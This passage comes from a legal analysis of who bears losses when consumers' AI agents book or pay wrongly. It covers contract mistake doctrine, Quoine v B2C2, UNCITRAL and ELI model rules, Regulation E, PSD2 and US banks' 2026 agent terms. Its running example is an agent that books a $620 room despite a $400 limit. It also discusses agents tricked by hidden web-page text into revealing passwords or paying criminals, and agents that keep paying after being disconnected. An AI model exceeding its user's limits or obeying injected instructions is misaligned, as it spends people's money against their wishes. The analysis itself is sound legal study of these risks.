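Stern and Greenwood believe that section 10 lets customers reverse mistakes made by their AI agents, but this is hard to reconcile with the section's wording. They sensibly advise providers to let customers review each purchase before it becomes final, partly because a customer who had the chance to correct an error and didn't has arguably ratified the purchase.

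Section 10's right for individuals applies only to errors that an individual made. A consumer who wrote "refundable, under $400" made no error, and the comments treat an electronic agent's error as a system error, which the right does not cover. The individual must also have made the error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and the rest of the section indicates that this means the agent of whoever received the mistaken order. The hotel received the order, but the consumer gave instructions only to their own agent, which then dealt with the hotel. The right therefore does not cover even a consumer who accidentally types $4,000 instead of $400 in a message to their agent.

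The hotel might also point out that its page showed a summary before payment. The agent clicked through the summary, and section 10 does not settle whether a review step that no human saw counts as an opportunity to correct the error.

The right fits much better when the retailer runs the agent. Suppose a customer sets Amazon's price-watching tool to buy a blender from Amazon at $900 when they meant $90. The customer has made an error while dealing with the seller's electronic agent, so they can undo the purchase if Amazon gave them no chance to catch the mistake.

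Another part of section 10 might become useful to consumers later. If two parties agree to use a security procedure that detects errors, and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. For example, a hotel and a consumer might agree that the hotel will check each booking against a signed mandate. If the hotel skipped the check and accepted a $620 booking despite a $400 limit, the consumer would have an argument for undoing the booking. No court seems to have considered this. Where neither right applies, section 10 refers the parties to other law, including the law of mistake.

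### Mistake, and what the seller knew

Courts sometimes release a person from a contract they entered by mistake, but the conditions are strict when only one side was mistaken. Stern and Greenwood summarize the American rule, from section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that harms the person who made it, and that person must not bear the risk of the mistake. It must also be true either that the other party knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

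Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The customer assumed that the agent would book the right city, and the error harms her. The remaining two conditions are more difficult. She may bear the risk if the provider warned her that the agent makes mistakes, or if everyone knows that agents do. The warning isn't a term of her contract with the hotel, but the hotel could use it as evidence that she knowingly took a chance. And a hotel in France has no reason to suspect a mistake when someone books a room. They ask whether the answer would change if the agent had left a note saying that the guest was coming for a conference in Texas.

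The most detailed judgment on mistakes between automated traders is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a digital currency exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, the standing offers that keep a market active. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems. In the series of errors that followed, the exchange automatically closed out two customers' positions, buying the currency ether for them at the best price on offer.

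The best price on offer came from B2C2, another trading company. Its program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when the exchange showed too few orders to calculate a normal one, while the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken and B2C2 knew it. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party made a mistake about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Neither company's staff knew about the trades until after they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

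The court looked to the programmer's knowledge. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and they did only what their programmers had set them up to do. The majority asked whether B2C2's programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and had intended to exploit this. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the trade, so the knowledge of a trader who noticed a mistake and let the program keep running would still count. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price mainly to keep the software working and to protect the company against unexpected events. The majority found no such knowledge and upheld the contracts.

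The majority also held that the customers had made no mistake about a term. The programs had arrived at the price as designed, and the customers' only mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. This reasoning is a problem for anyone who uses an AI agent, because a hotel could argue that the room's price and cancellation terms were on the page, that the agent accepted them, and that the consumer was wrong only in assuming that the agent would follow instructions.

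One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought it artificial to look for knowledge of a future mistake in a programmer's mind, and called computers "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades. Any trader would have seen at once that a price 250 times the market rate came from a serious error, as B2C2 itself did the next morning. Mance's approach seems better suited to AI agents because it doesn't require anyone to trace an order back to a programmer's decision, and no engineer at an agent provider decided that this consumer should get a non-refundable room.

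The trial judge expected the law to develop, especially where a computer has artificial intelligence and "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". But in the hotel case, what matters is what the hotel knew, and its booking page is probably an ordinary deterministic program, so the majority's test is fairly easy to apply. The consumer loses because plenty of guests choose non-refundable rooms deliberately, so the people who set up the page had no reason to think that only a mistaken guest would book one. The test is harder to apply when the seller also uses an AI agent.

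### Rules written for automated buyers

Two international bodies have since drafted rules for this kind of problem. Neither set binds a court unless a legislature enacts it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL 2025). The model law covers both deterministic and unpredictable systems. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, and an online platform's rules can serve as that agreement. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. The guide suggests identifying that person by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited. A provider such as Meta has considerable control over its agent, but the consumer set it to work and wanted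 the room, so the action would more likely be attributed to the consumer. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

Under Article 8, however, the hotel cannot rely on the agent's action if the consumer could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that the consumer did not expect it. According to the guide, the rule is meant for actions so far from what a party wanted that the party would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. The parties can agree to exclude the rule, so a hotel could try to do so in its standard terms. Article 8 is also optional. Some negotiators of the model law thought that existing contract law was sufficient and that a special rule might interfere with it.

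The condition about the consumer's expectations could become easier to meet as agents improve. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the best models almost never exceeded a budget. A consumer who uses one of those models can more credibly claim not to have expected a $620 booking than someone who uses a model known to overspend. By the same reasoning, providers' warnings that agents make mistakes could weaken the claim. According to the guide, though, users may not understand information about how a system works, so a warning need not be decisive.

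The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, published in May 2025, deal specifically with consumers. The institute is an independent organization that proposes improvements to European law. Like UNCITRAL, it treats AI agents, which it calls digital assistants, as tools. But according to its summary of a launch event, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. As described there, the consumer's protection does not depend on what the seller knew, so the hotel could lose the booking even though nothing about it looked wrong.

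The rules also try to prevent such disputes. Under article 6, suppliers of digital assistants must let the consumer either confirm a purchase or object to it, or allow them to opt out entirely. Other articles cover conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about sellers they know to be a problem. These obligations resemble a legal agent's duties of loyalty and care, but they fall on the company, not the software. At the launch event, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, similarly questioned whether the rules really differ from agency theory.

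Tang also worried that article 22 is unfair to sellers when an assistant behaves unpredictably. This seems to be the strongest objection, since the hotel cannot choose or inspect the consumer's agent. The model rules include provisions on suppliers' liability to third parties, which might let a seller recover its loss from the company that supplied the assistant. That would work much like a human assistant's implied promise of authority. Tang and Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who also spoke, warned that heavy obligations on suppliers could discourage innovation.

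In *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, Twigg-Flesner (2025) recommends the rules as a template for UK consumer law, though he is not a neutral judge because he helped lead the drafting. The European Law Institute has also started work with UNCITRAL on model contract terms for automated purchases, a project due to run until March 2027 (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). These terms could reach consumers sooner than legislation because companies can adopt them voluntarily.

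### The hotel room under each rule

The table gives the likely result for two versions of the booking. In the first, the hotel's website receives an ordinary reservation for the $620 room. In the second, the agent also copies the consumer's conditions, "must be refundable, maximum $400", into the special requests box, and the website accepts the booking before anyone at the hotel reads them. The results are predictions, since no court appears to have decided such a case.

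| Rule | Ordinary booking | Booking with the conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law, if a human assistant had booked | Binding only if the consumer's own conduct suggested that the assistant had authority | Probably not binding |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, sections 9 and 14 | Binding, subject to the law of mistake | Binding, subject to the law of mistake |
| The same act, section 10, right to undo an individual's error | Probably no help | Probably no help |
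| US law of mistake | Probably binding | Uncertain, but the hotel arguably had reason to know |
| *Quoine*, majority | Binding | Probably binding |
| *Quoine*, dissent | Probably binding | Probably not binding |
| UNCITRAL model law without article 8 | Binding, subject to other law | Binding, subject to other law |
| UNCITRAL model law with article 8 | Probably binding | Probably not binding |
| European Law Institute, article 22 | Probably not binding | Probably not binding |

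Only the European Law Institute's rules clearly favor the consumer when an AI agent makes a mistake in an ordinary booking. Most of the other rules protect a buyer only when the seller could have noticed the mistake, and a mistaken $620 booking looks like any other. An order for 100 self-heating mugs, another of Stern and Greenwood's examples, might make a store suspicious, but the typical agent mistake is a plausible purchase.

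Sending the consumer's conditions with the order would therefore strengthen the consumer's position under several of the rules, and would take almost no effort. A hotel whose system can read those conditions would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to know the order broke them. Hotels might respond by refusing orders with conditions attached, but that would at least prevent the wrong booking.

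The consumer's conduct after discovering the mistake also matters. Staying in the room would ratify a booking made by a human assistant, and a court would probably treat it as acceptance of an AI agent's booking too. A consumer who wants to contest the contract should complain promptly and stay elsewhere, at the risk of paying for both rooms.

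## Mistakes paid from a bank account

A consumer who cannot get out of the contract may be able to recover the money from their bank if payment law treats the payment as unauthorized. In the United States, this rarely helps when the agent made a mistake, because someone who gives another person access to their account is liable for what that person does with it until they tell the bank to stop. The consumer is much better protected when a criminal takes over the agent, or when the agent keeps paying after the consumer warns the bank. In October and November 2026, several large US banks adopted terms that shift these losses to the customer, but federal law probably overrides part of them.

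The main US rules are in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a guide for banks, the rules cover debit cards, prepaid accounts, automated clearing house payments and person-to-person transfers. They also apply to instant payments, so a bank may have to refund its customer even if it cannot get the money back from the recipient. Credit cards have separate rules, and the Act does not protect business accounts.

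### What counts as an unauthorized transfer

Under section 1005.2(m) of Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The regulation doesn't define actual authority, so a court would probably take the meaning from agency law.

The definition has an exception for anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to start transfers. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. The exception does not cover someone who obtained the access device through fraud or robbery.

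The regulation's official commentary applies the exception to helpers who exceed their permission. A consumer who gives a relative or co-worker a card and permission to use it is fully liable for transfers beyond that permission, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting the helper's transfers. If a human assistant used the consumer's debit card for the $620 booking, the bank would owe no refund, even though the assistant had no actual authority to make it. The rule is harsh, but the bank cannot see private instructions, while the consumer chose the helper and can cut off access.

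### How much the consumer can lose

When a transfer is unauthorized, the consumer's liability depends mainly on how quickly they report it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article for bank compliance staff by a Federal Reserve specialist, explains the limits for a lost or stolen access device. A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. A consumer who waits longer, but reports within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer, is liable for at most

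min(500, min(50, *A*) + *B*) dollars.

*A* is the total of unauthorized transfers up to the end of the second business day, and *B* is the total of later ones that the bank can prove a timely report would have prevented.

Suppose a consumer learns on Monday that a thief has their card. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the consumer calls the bank on Friday. The consumer owes $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second, which brings the total to the $500 limit. If the thief had taken the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, the consumer would owe only $150.

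After the 60 days, the consumer's liability for further transfers has no upper limit. In another of Benton's examples, the bank sends a statement on January 30 showing the $100 and $600 thefts, and the thief takes another $400 on April 10. The consumer reports all three thefts the next day and can owe $900, which is the $500 from before plus the new $400. The bank again has to prove that an earlier report would have prevented the last transfer.

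If no access device was lost or stolen, the $50 and $500 tiers don't apply, and a consumer who reports the transfer within 60 days of the statement owes nothing. This could matter when a criminal controls a consumer's agent remotely without ever learning the password.

### How to make a claim

The consumer starts by reporting an "error", a term that covers more than unauthorized transfers. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, also lists incorrect transfers, transfers missing from a statement, the bank's own arithmetic mistakes, wrong amounts of cash from a machine, transfers the bank has not properly identified, and requests for information about a transfer. The procedure is the same for most of them:

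1. The consumer tells the bank, by phone or in writing, which account is affected and why they believe there is an error. The bank must receive this within 60 days after sending the statement that first shows the error. It may ask for written confirmation within 10 business days of a phone call.
2. The bank starts investigating promptly. It cannot insist that the consumer first complain to the store or file a police report.
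3. The bank finishes within 10 business days, or takes up to 45 calendar days if it credits the disputed amount to the account in the meantime. It may hold back up to $50 if it has reason to believe that an unauthorized transfer occurred. For point-of-sale debit card purchases, the longer limit is 90 days.
4. If the bank finds an error, it corrects it within one business day. If it finds none, it explains why in writing and can take back the provisional credit. It must then honor checks and preauthorized payments for five business days without overdraft fees, to the extent that the credit would have covered them.

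A bank must treat a disputed transfer as unauthorized unless it can prove that the transfer was authorized. It must also look beyond the payment instruction if its other records might help. In 2019 the CFPB found that one institution had broken the rules by automatically rejecting claims from customers who had previously bought from the same merchant.

A record that the correct password was entered does not show who entered it, so a consumer can benefit when the bank bears the burden of proof. But a consumer who complains truthfully about an AI agent may give the bank the evidence its records lack. A consumer who writes "I gave my agent the card and it booked the wrong room" has told the bank that they furnished the card.

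If the bank breaks the Act's rules, the consumer can sue within a year for their actual loss, plus $100 to $1,000 and attorney's fees. A court can triple the damages if, for example, the bank failed to give provisional credit on time and did not investigate in good faith.

The category of incorrect transfers probably covers only mismatches between the instruction a bank received and the transfer that took place, so it is unlikely to help someone whose agent overspent. If an outside agent submits a $620 payment and the bank sends $620, there is no mismatch. A second debit is arguably incorrect, however, when the agent submits one order and the store takes the money twice.

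Customers may be better protected when the bank itself runs the agent. A customer who tells the bank's own agent to send $400 has instructed the bank. If the agent sends $620, the bank has arguably made an incorrect transfer, which it must correct whether or not anyone acted without authority. The customer might therefore recover money from the bank that they would have lost if an outside agent had made the same mistake.

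### Whether an AI agent is a "person"

Both the definition of an unauthorized transfer and the exception for furnished access refer to a "person". Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, such as a corporation. Meta is therefore a person, but its agent Muse is not, because software is not a legal entity, as Stern and Greenwood note. Even so, the exception may still apply to AI agents, so the consumer may not get a refund.

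The consumer's claim also requires that a "person" other than the consumer initiated the transfer, and it fails whether the agent is treated as a tool, its provider's act, or software acting alone. If the agent is merely a tool, as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats it, the consumer initiated the transfer, so it cannot be unauthorized. If the agent provider initiated it, a person other than the consumer did act, but the exception applies because the consumer gave that person access. If only the software initiated it, neither the definition nor the exception applies.

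The consumer's best argument is that the provider initiated the transfer but never received an access device. Someone who types a bank password into an agent run by the provider cannot argue this. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version in force from May, expressly counts a username and password as an access device. But when Muse pays with a single-use virtual card, Meta never handles the consumer's own card number. A consumer could argue that a credential made only for the agent is not an access device, because the consumer cannot use it. The bank would reply that the consumer handed over the power to pay, whatever form it took.

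If the consumer won that point, the limits on the agent's authority would matter. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets all of the user's stated conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user might dispute the payment as unauthorized, arguing that a workable connection was an implied condition. Goodwin expects such challenges. A breach of a stated $400 limit would be much easier to prove than a breach of an implied condition.

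The consumer would also have to show that they received no benefit. A consumer who takes the flight or stays in the hotel room has received one. A consumer who rejects the booking immediately has a better case, although the bank could argue that a valid ticket or reservation is a benefit even if the buyer doesn't want it. If the agent pays the wrong person, the consumer has clearly received no benefit.

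Courts and regulators have not settled whether an AI agent counts as someone the consumer gave access to, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, a report in the Swedish business publication Realtid. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025), a law firm's guide for developers, treats legal authorization under the Act as a threshold question for any agent that makes payments. But when an agent that holds the customer's login makes a plain mistake, most of the available readings favor the bank.

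### When a criminal controls the agent

The CFPB's guidance is more favorable to consumers when a criminal steals access to their account. In one of its examples, a consumer shares account details with a merchant, lender or employer. A criminal hacks into that company's computers, takes the details and sends money from the consumer's account. The transfer is unauthorized even though the consumer shared the details willingly. The same reasoning should protect a consumer if a criminal steals their bank login from an agent provider.

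A bank cannot increase a consumer's liability because of carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a debit card, so it should not be able to do so because the consumer trusted an insecure agent. The exception for furnished access still covers payments by the agent provider itself, but not payments by a thief.

Prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page gives the agent false instructions, is a harder case. Suppose the agent follows those instructions and reveals the bank password, and a criminal then logs in and takes $620. That transfer fits the CFPB's examples closely. If the agent is instead tricked into sending the $620 itself, the criminal never obtains an access device. The bank can compare the payment to one made by a human helper who believed a con artist's story. The consumer gave the helper access, so the exception probably applies.

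The consumer can answer that the criminal really initiated the payment by controlling the agent. That seems fair when the planted text specified both the payee and the amount. It fits less well when the agent set out to buy a real product and was misled by a false advertisement. Either the bank or the consumer could therefore bear the $620 loss, depending on how the criminal manipulated the agent.

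### When the agent keeps paying after the consumer says stop

A consumer who disconnects an agent in the provider's app withdraws the agent's actual authority, but the exception for furnished access still applies until the consumer tells the bank. If the agent pays for a hotel room in the meantime, the consumer may bear the full cost.

Once the consumer notifies the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorized, any later transfers by the agent are unauthorized, and the consumer owes nothing for them. Benton explains that, for the liability limits, notice counts as given once the consumer has taken the steps reasonably necessary to inform the bank, even if no particular employee receives the message. It is sensible to disconnect the agent, change the bank password, and send the bank a message that names the agent and says its transfers are no longer authorized.

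### What the banks did in autumn 2026

On October 22, 2026, the news site Axios reported that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents in their customers' online accounts. An Axios reporter told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*) that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) links the problem to the growing popularity of agents such as Muse. Much of this activity was probably authorized under Regulation E because the customers had let the agents in, although news reports called it unauthorized because the banks had not approved it.

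Some banks had already begun to block the agents. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026), a financial technology newsletter, dates the first blocks to about a week before the Axios report and names JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley. It adds that some of the same banks are helping Meta design an official way for its agent to reach accounts. Colliander reports the changes to terms and the warnings that followed.

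| Date in 2026 | Bank | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 27 | JPMorgan Chase | Barred third parties from logging in with a customer's details, and made customers who let in an outside AI agent bear all losses, including those from unintended acts |
| October 27 | Bank of America | Warned customers against giving their login details to AI agents |
| Week of November 16 | Citi | Made customers bear the loss even if an agent leaks their login or a criminal hacks it |
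| Week of November 16 | PNC | Changed its terms on AI agents |
| By November 23 | Citizens | Emailed customers a similar message |
| November 24 | Wells Fargo | Added a section on outside AI agents to its online banking agreement |

Wells Fargo's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and may restrict or block such tools. The agreement itself goes further. Its new section 15, as quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), states that an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank need not verify them, and it does "not monitor, screen, or review" what agents do. These terms apply even when an agent acts on manipulated input, which would include prompt injection.

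Customers must keep their agents within the authority they have granted them and make sure the instructions are accurate and complete. They must also withdraw an agent's access properly and on time, keep evidence that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. The customer remains responsible for the agent's acts until the bank has notice of the withdrawal. The bank can also require customers to register their agents. The bank's definition of an AI agent includes software that isn't autonomous, so Faisal suggests that a scheduled bookkeeping script might qualify.

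These terms extend to AI agents an approach the bank already took to human delegates. Under the Wells Fargo agreement from May, a customer who appoints a human delegate is responsible for all of the delegate's transactions, including ones the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. The demand for evidence is newer. According to Colliander, the trade newspaper American Banker reported that Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to make a customer's liability depend on proof that they withdrew an agent's access.

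The bank says customers can grant and withdraw access outside its systems, so it cannot always see when they do. That is a good reason to require notice, but a weaker one to demand evidence from a customer who has given it, because the bank can see its own messages. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, asked American Banker what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop, but the agent carries on.

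Banks also restrict outside agents because they have not vetted them, and because an agent with a customer's password can do nearly everything the customer can. Sucharita Kodali of the research firm Forrester considers it reasonable for the banks to act early, while few people use agents. But banks also have a commercial interest in keeping these agents out. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, observes that they are shutting out other companies' agents while building their own, and Citi's new terms do not apply to its own agents. Outside agents could also make deposits more expensive for banks by moving customers' savings to whichever bank paid the most interest.

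### Whether the new terms override the Act

The Act does not allow any agreement to waive the rights it gives consumers. The CFPB guidance adds that a bank violates the Act if its agreement even attempts to restrict those rights. Wells Fargo's liability terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", as Faisal reports, and JPMorgan's terms contain a similar reservation. Regulation E should therefore override both banks' terms wherever they conflict with it.

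For ordinary mistakes, the new terms may conflict little with the Act. A customer who gave an agent their bank password was probably liable for its mistakes before November, and the new terms mostly restate that liability. The terms matter more for someone who gave the agent only a limited credential. If that person has a right to a refund under the Act, a clause that deems the payment authorized cannot remove that right.

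A bank might argue that the clause creates actual authority because the customer agreed to it. The CFPB accepts that a consumer can give a third party actual authority. But that authority normally comes from what the consumer tells the agent, and a customer who accepts a general clause in a banking agreement has not told an agent to ignore a $400 limit. Kacy Kim, who teaches marketing at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals, not every click. If banks could create authority by declaring it, the ban on waivers would have little effect.

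The conflict is clearest for stolen logins. Citi's terms make the customer responsible when a criminal hacks an agent, while the CFPB treats a transfer by someone who hacked a third party as unauthorized. For the reasons given above, Wells Fargo's rule on manipulated input is easier to defend when the agent sent the money than when a criminal obtained and used the password.

The demand for evidence also seems unenforceable as a condition for a refund. Under Regulation E, a consumer ends the exception for furnished access by notifying the bank, and doesn't have to prove that they cancelled access in another company's app. The bank also has the burden of proof and cannot delay its investigation to wait for the consumer's documents. A screenshot of the cancelled access would still help in a dispute.

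Even an unenforceable term can cost customers money. Someone who reads that they use an agent "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may never file a claim that they would have won. The reservation for applicable law protects only customers who know what the law is. A clear ruling may also take a long time, because Wells Fargo's agreement bars class actions and sends most disputes to binding arbitration, where a decision does not bind other arbitrators or courts.

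Regulators may act sooner. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that they are examining whether lenders are unfairly trying to hold customers liable, and its *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses. An inquiry into fairness could cover more than the Act's ban on waivers, since a term might mislead customers about their rights even if no bank enforced it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers also expect lawsuits.

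### Unauthorized payments in the EU and the UK

European law has no automatic exception for people the consumer gave access to. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain nearly the same rule.

Suppose an agent pays €620 for a hotel room despite a €400 limit. The bank can say that it received the right password and security code, which is how the customer agreed to give consent, while the customer can say that they never consented to paying more than €400. Under PSD2, the bank's record that someone used the card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment. This gives the customer an argument that Regulation E would probably rule out. A court might still decide, however, that someone who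 lets an agent enter the codes has consented to whatever it submits.

The customer will often see the payment before it goes through. PSD2 generally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, meaning proof of identity from two separate sources, such as a password and a phone. The approval must also be tied to the particular amount and payee. A customer who sees "€620" in the banking app can refuse the payment. If they approve it without looking, they have almost certainly consented. Like a payment limit, this check probably won't prevent an agent from mistakenly booking a non-refundable room if the price is acceptable. Banks can also skip the check for some payments, such as small or low-risk ones.

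In the EU and UK, the bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. A US bank can investigate for 10 business days before it credits anything. European customers must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. They bear up to €50 of losses in the EU, and £35 in the UK, if a card or login was lost, stolen or misappropriated. They generally bear none if the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, unless they acted fraudulently.

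European customers can bear the full loss, however, if they were grossly negligent with their security details. American consumers do not face this risk. A European bank could argue that giving a password to an unapproved AI agent was grossly negligent, especially if the bank had warned customers against doing so. The bank would have to prove more than ordinary carelessness. When an agent is hijacked, European law provides a faster refund than Regulation E, but the refund may be less certain.

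Customers also have a right to a refund for an authorized payment that a seller initiates, including a card payment, if they did not agree to an exact amount in advance and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. They must ask within eight weeks. This right might apply if an agent gives a hotel permission to charge the card later without a stated total. It does not apply if the agent accepts a price of €620 at checkout, because the agent has then agreed to an exact amount.

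The company behind the agent may also have duties under PSD2. A business that starts payments from customers' bank accounts generally needs a license to provide payment initiation services. If such a payment is unauthorized, the customer's bank refunds it first and can then recover the money from the company responsible. The licensed company has to prove that its part of the process worked without a technical fault. It is unclear whether an agent misreading the word "refundable" would count as a technical fault. These rules probably don't cover an agent that only types a card number into a hotel's website.

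The EU plans to replace much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The regulation strengthens protection against criminals who impersonate a customer's bank, but the European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the basic test of whether the payer had given permission. Because the regulation has a long transition period, PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026. The UK will keep its own rules.

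Technical changes may do more to settle whether a customer consented. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* describes how the EU's planned digital identity wallets could carry a statement of an agent's authority, including its spending cap, its duration and the actions it covers. If a bank received a €400 cap with a €620 payment, it would find it much harder to claim that the customer had consented.

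### The hotel room paid by debit card

Suppose the consumer saved a debit card with the agent, the agent used it to book the $620 room, and the hotel has taken the money. The consumer calls their bank on the day the charge appears and reports it as unauthorized.

If the bank hasn't finished investigating after 10 business days, it might provisionally credit $570, holding back the permitted $50. It then learns that the consumer saved the card with the agent and asked it to book a hotel. The bank will probably conclude the payment was authorized and take the $570 back. The card networks' zero-liability rules, which can reduce a debit cardholder's loss below the limits in Regulation E, don't help because they too cover only unauthorized payments.

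The table compares this with other ways the same $620 could leave the account. The European columns assume an equivalent payment in local currency. All the results are predictions.

| What happened | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored the price limit, and the consumer never saw the payment | Consumer probably bears $620 | Uncertain: depends on what the consumer consented to | Same as the EU |
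| The consumer approved the exact payment in the banking app | Consumer bears $620 | Consumer bears the full amount | Same as the EU |
| A criminal stole the card details from the agent provider, and the consumer reported it promptly | Consumer bears at most $50, often nothing | Consumer bears at most €50, unless grossly negligent | Consumer bears at most £35, unless grossly negligent |
| Hidden text made the agent pay a criminal | Uncertain, but the bank has the better argument | Uncertain | Uncertain |
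| The consumer disconnected the agent but did not tell the bank, and the agent then paid | Consumer probably bears $620 | Uncertain, though the consumer can argue that consent had ended | Same as the EU |
| The agent paid after the consumer had told the bank to refuse it | Bank bears $620 | Bank probably bears the full amount | Same as the EU |

If the US bank must refund the consumer, it may be able to pass the loss to the hotel through the card network. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a merchant can resist by proving that the cardholder properly authorized the payment, but it is not yet clear how to prove this when an AI agent placed the order.

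The consumer should describe the problem accurately, even though "unauthorized" sounds like the strongest claim. Falsely blaming a thief would be fraud, and the agent's log could show that the claim was false. An accurate description may also reveal another ground for a refund, such as a second charge for the same room or a hotel page that wrongly promised free cancellation.

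## Disputing a card charge made by an agent

A credit card gives the consumer more grounds for a dispute than a debit card, and the consumer can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. But nearly all of those grounds apply only when a thief made the charge or the seller was at fault, so a consumer whose agent booked the $620 non-refundable room will usually have to pay for it.

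Consumer law determines what the issuer owes the cardholder, while the card networks' chargeback rules determine whether the issuer can take the money back from the seller's bank. The chargeback rules are private contracts, and the consumer is not a party to them. If the law entitles the consumer to a refund, the issuer owes it even if it loses the chargeback. An issuer that wins a chargeback can also refund the consumer when no law requires it.

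### Charges the cardholder did not authorize

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder used the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. According to the regulation's official commentary, the cardholder owes nothing if the thief used only the card number, as in most online fraud, because the issuer had no means of checking who was using it. The issuer must prove that a disputed use was authorized.

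Cardholders who let a helper use their card can be liable for charges they did not permit if the helper had "apparent authority" to make them. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company allowed a pilot to charge fuel to its card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because, by handing over the card, it had led sellers to believe that he could use it. Under the commentary, cardholders are also liable when relatives or co-workers exceed their permission, and Regulation E has the same rule for debit cards.

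If a court treated an AI agent like the pilot, the $620 charge would be authorized. The charge would also be authorized if the court treated the agent as a tool, because the cardholder would then have made it personally. Goodwin also considers the rule broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its actual authority. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that fights chargebacks for sellers, also leans toward treating such charges as authorized, but notes that regulators have not applied the definition to AI agents.

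The consumer has a better argument if the seller knew about the limit. A hotel that received the words "maximum $400" with a $620 order could hardly believe that the agent had authority to place it. A criminal who takes over the agent has no authority of any kind, so the $50 cap applies.

### Billing errors and broken contracts

Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute a "billing error", which includes a charge for goods or services that the consumer did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The commentary's examples include late delivery, delivery to the wrong place, and delivery of the wrong quantity or of goods that differ from those ordered. Complaints about the quality of goods the consumer has accepted are not billing errors.

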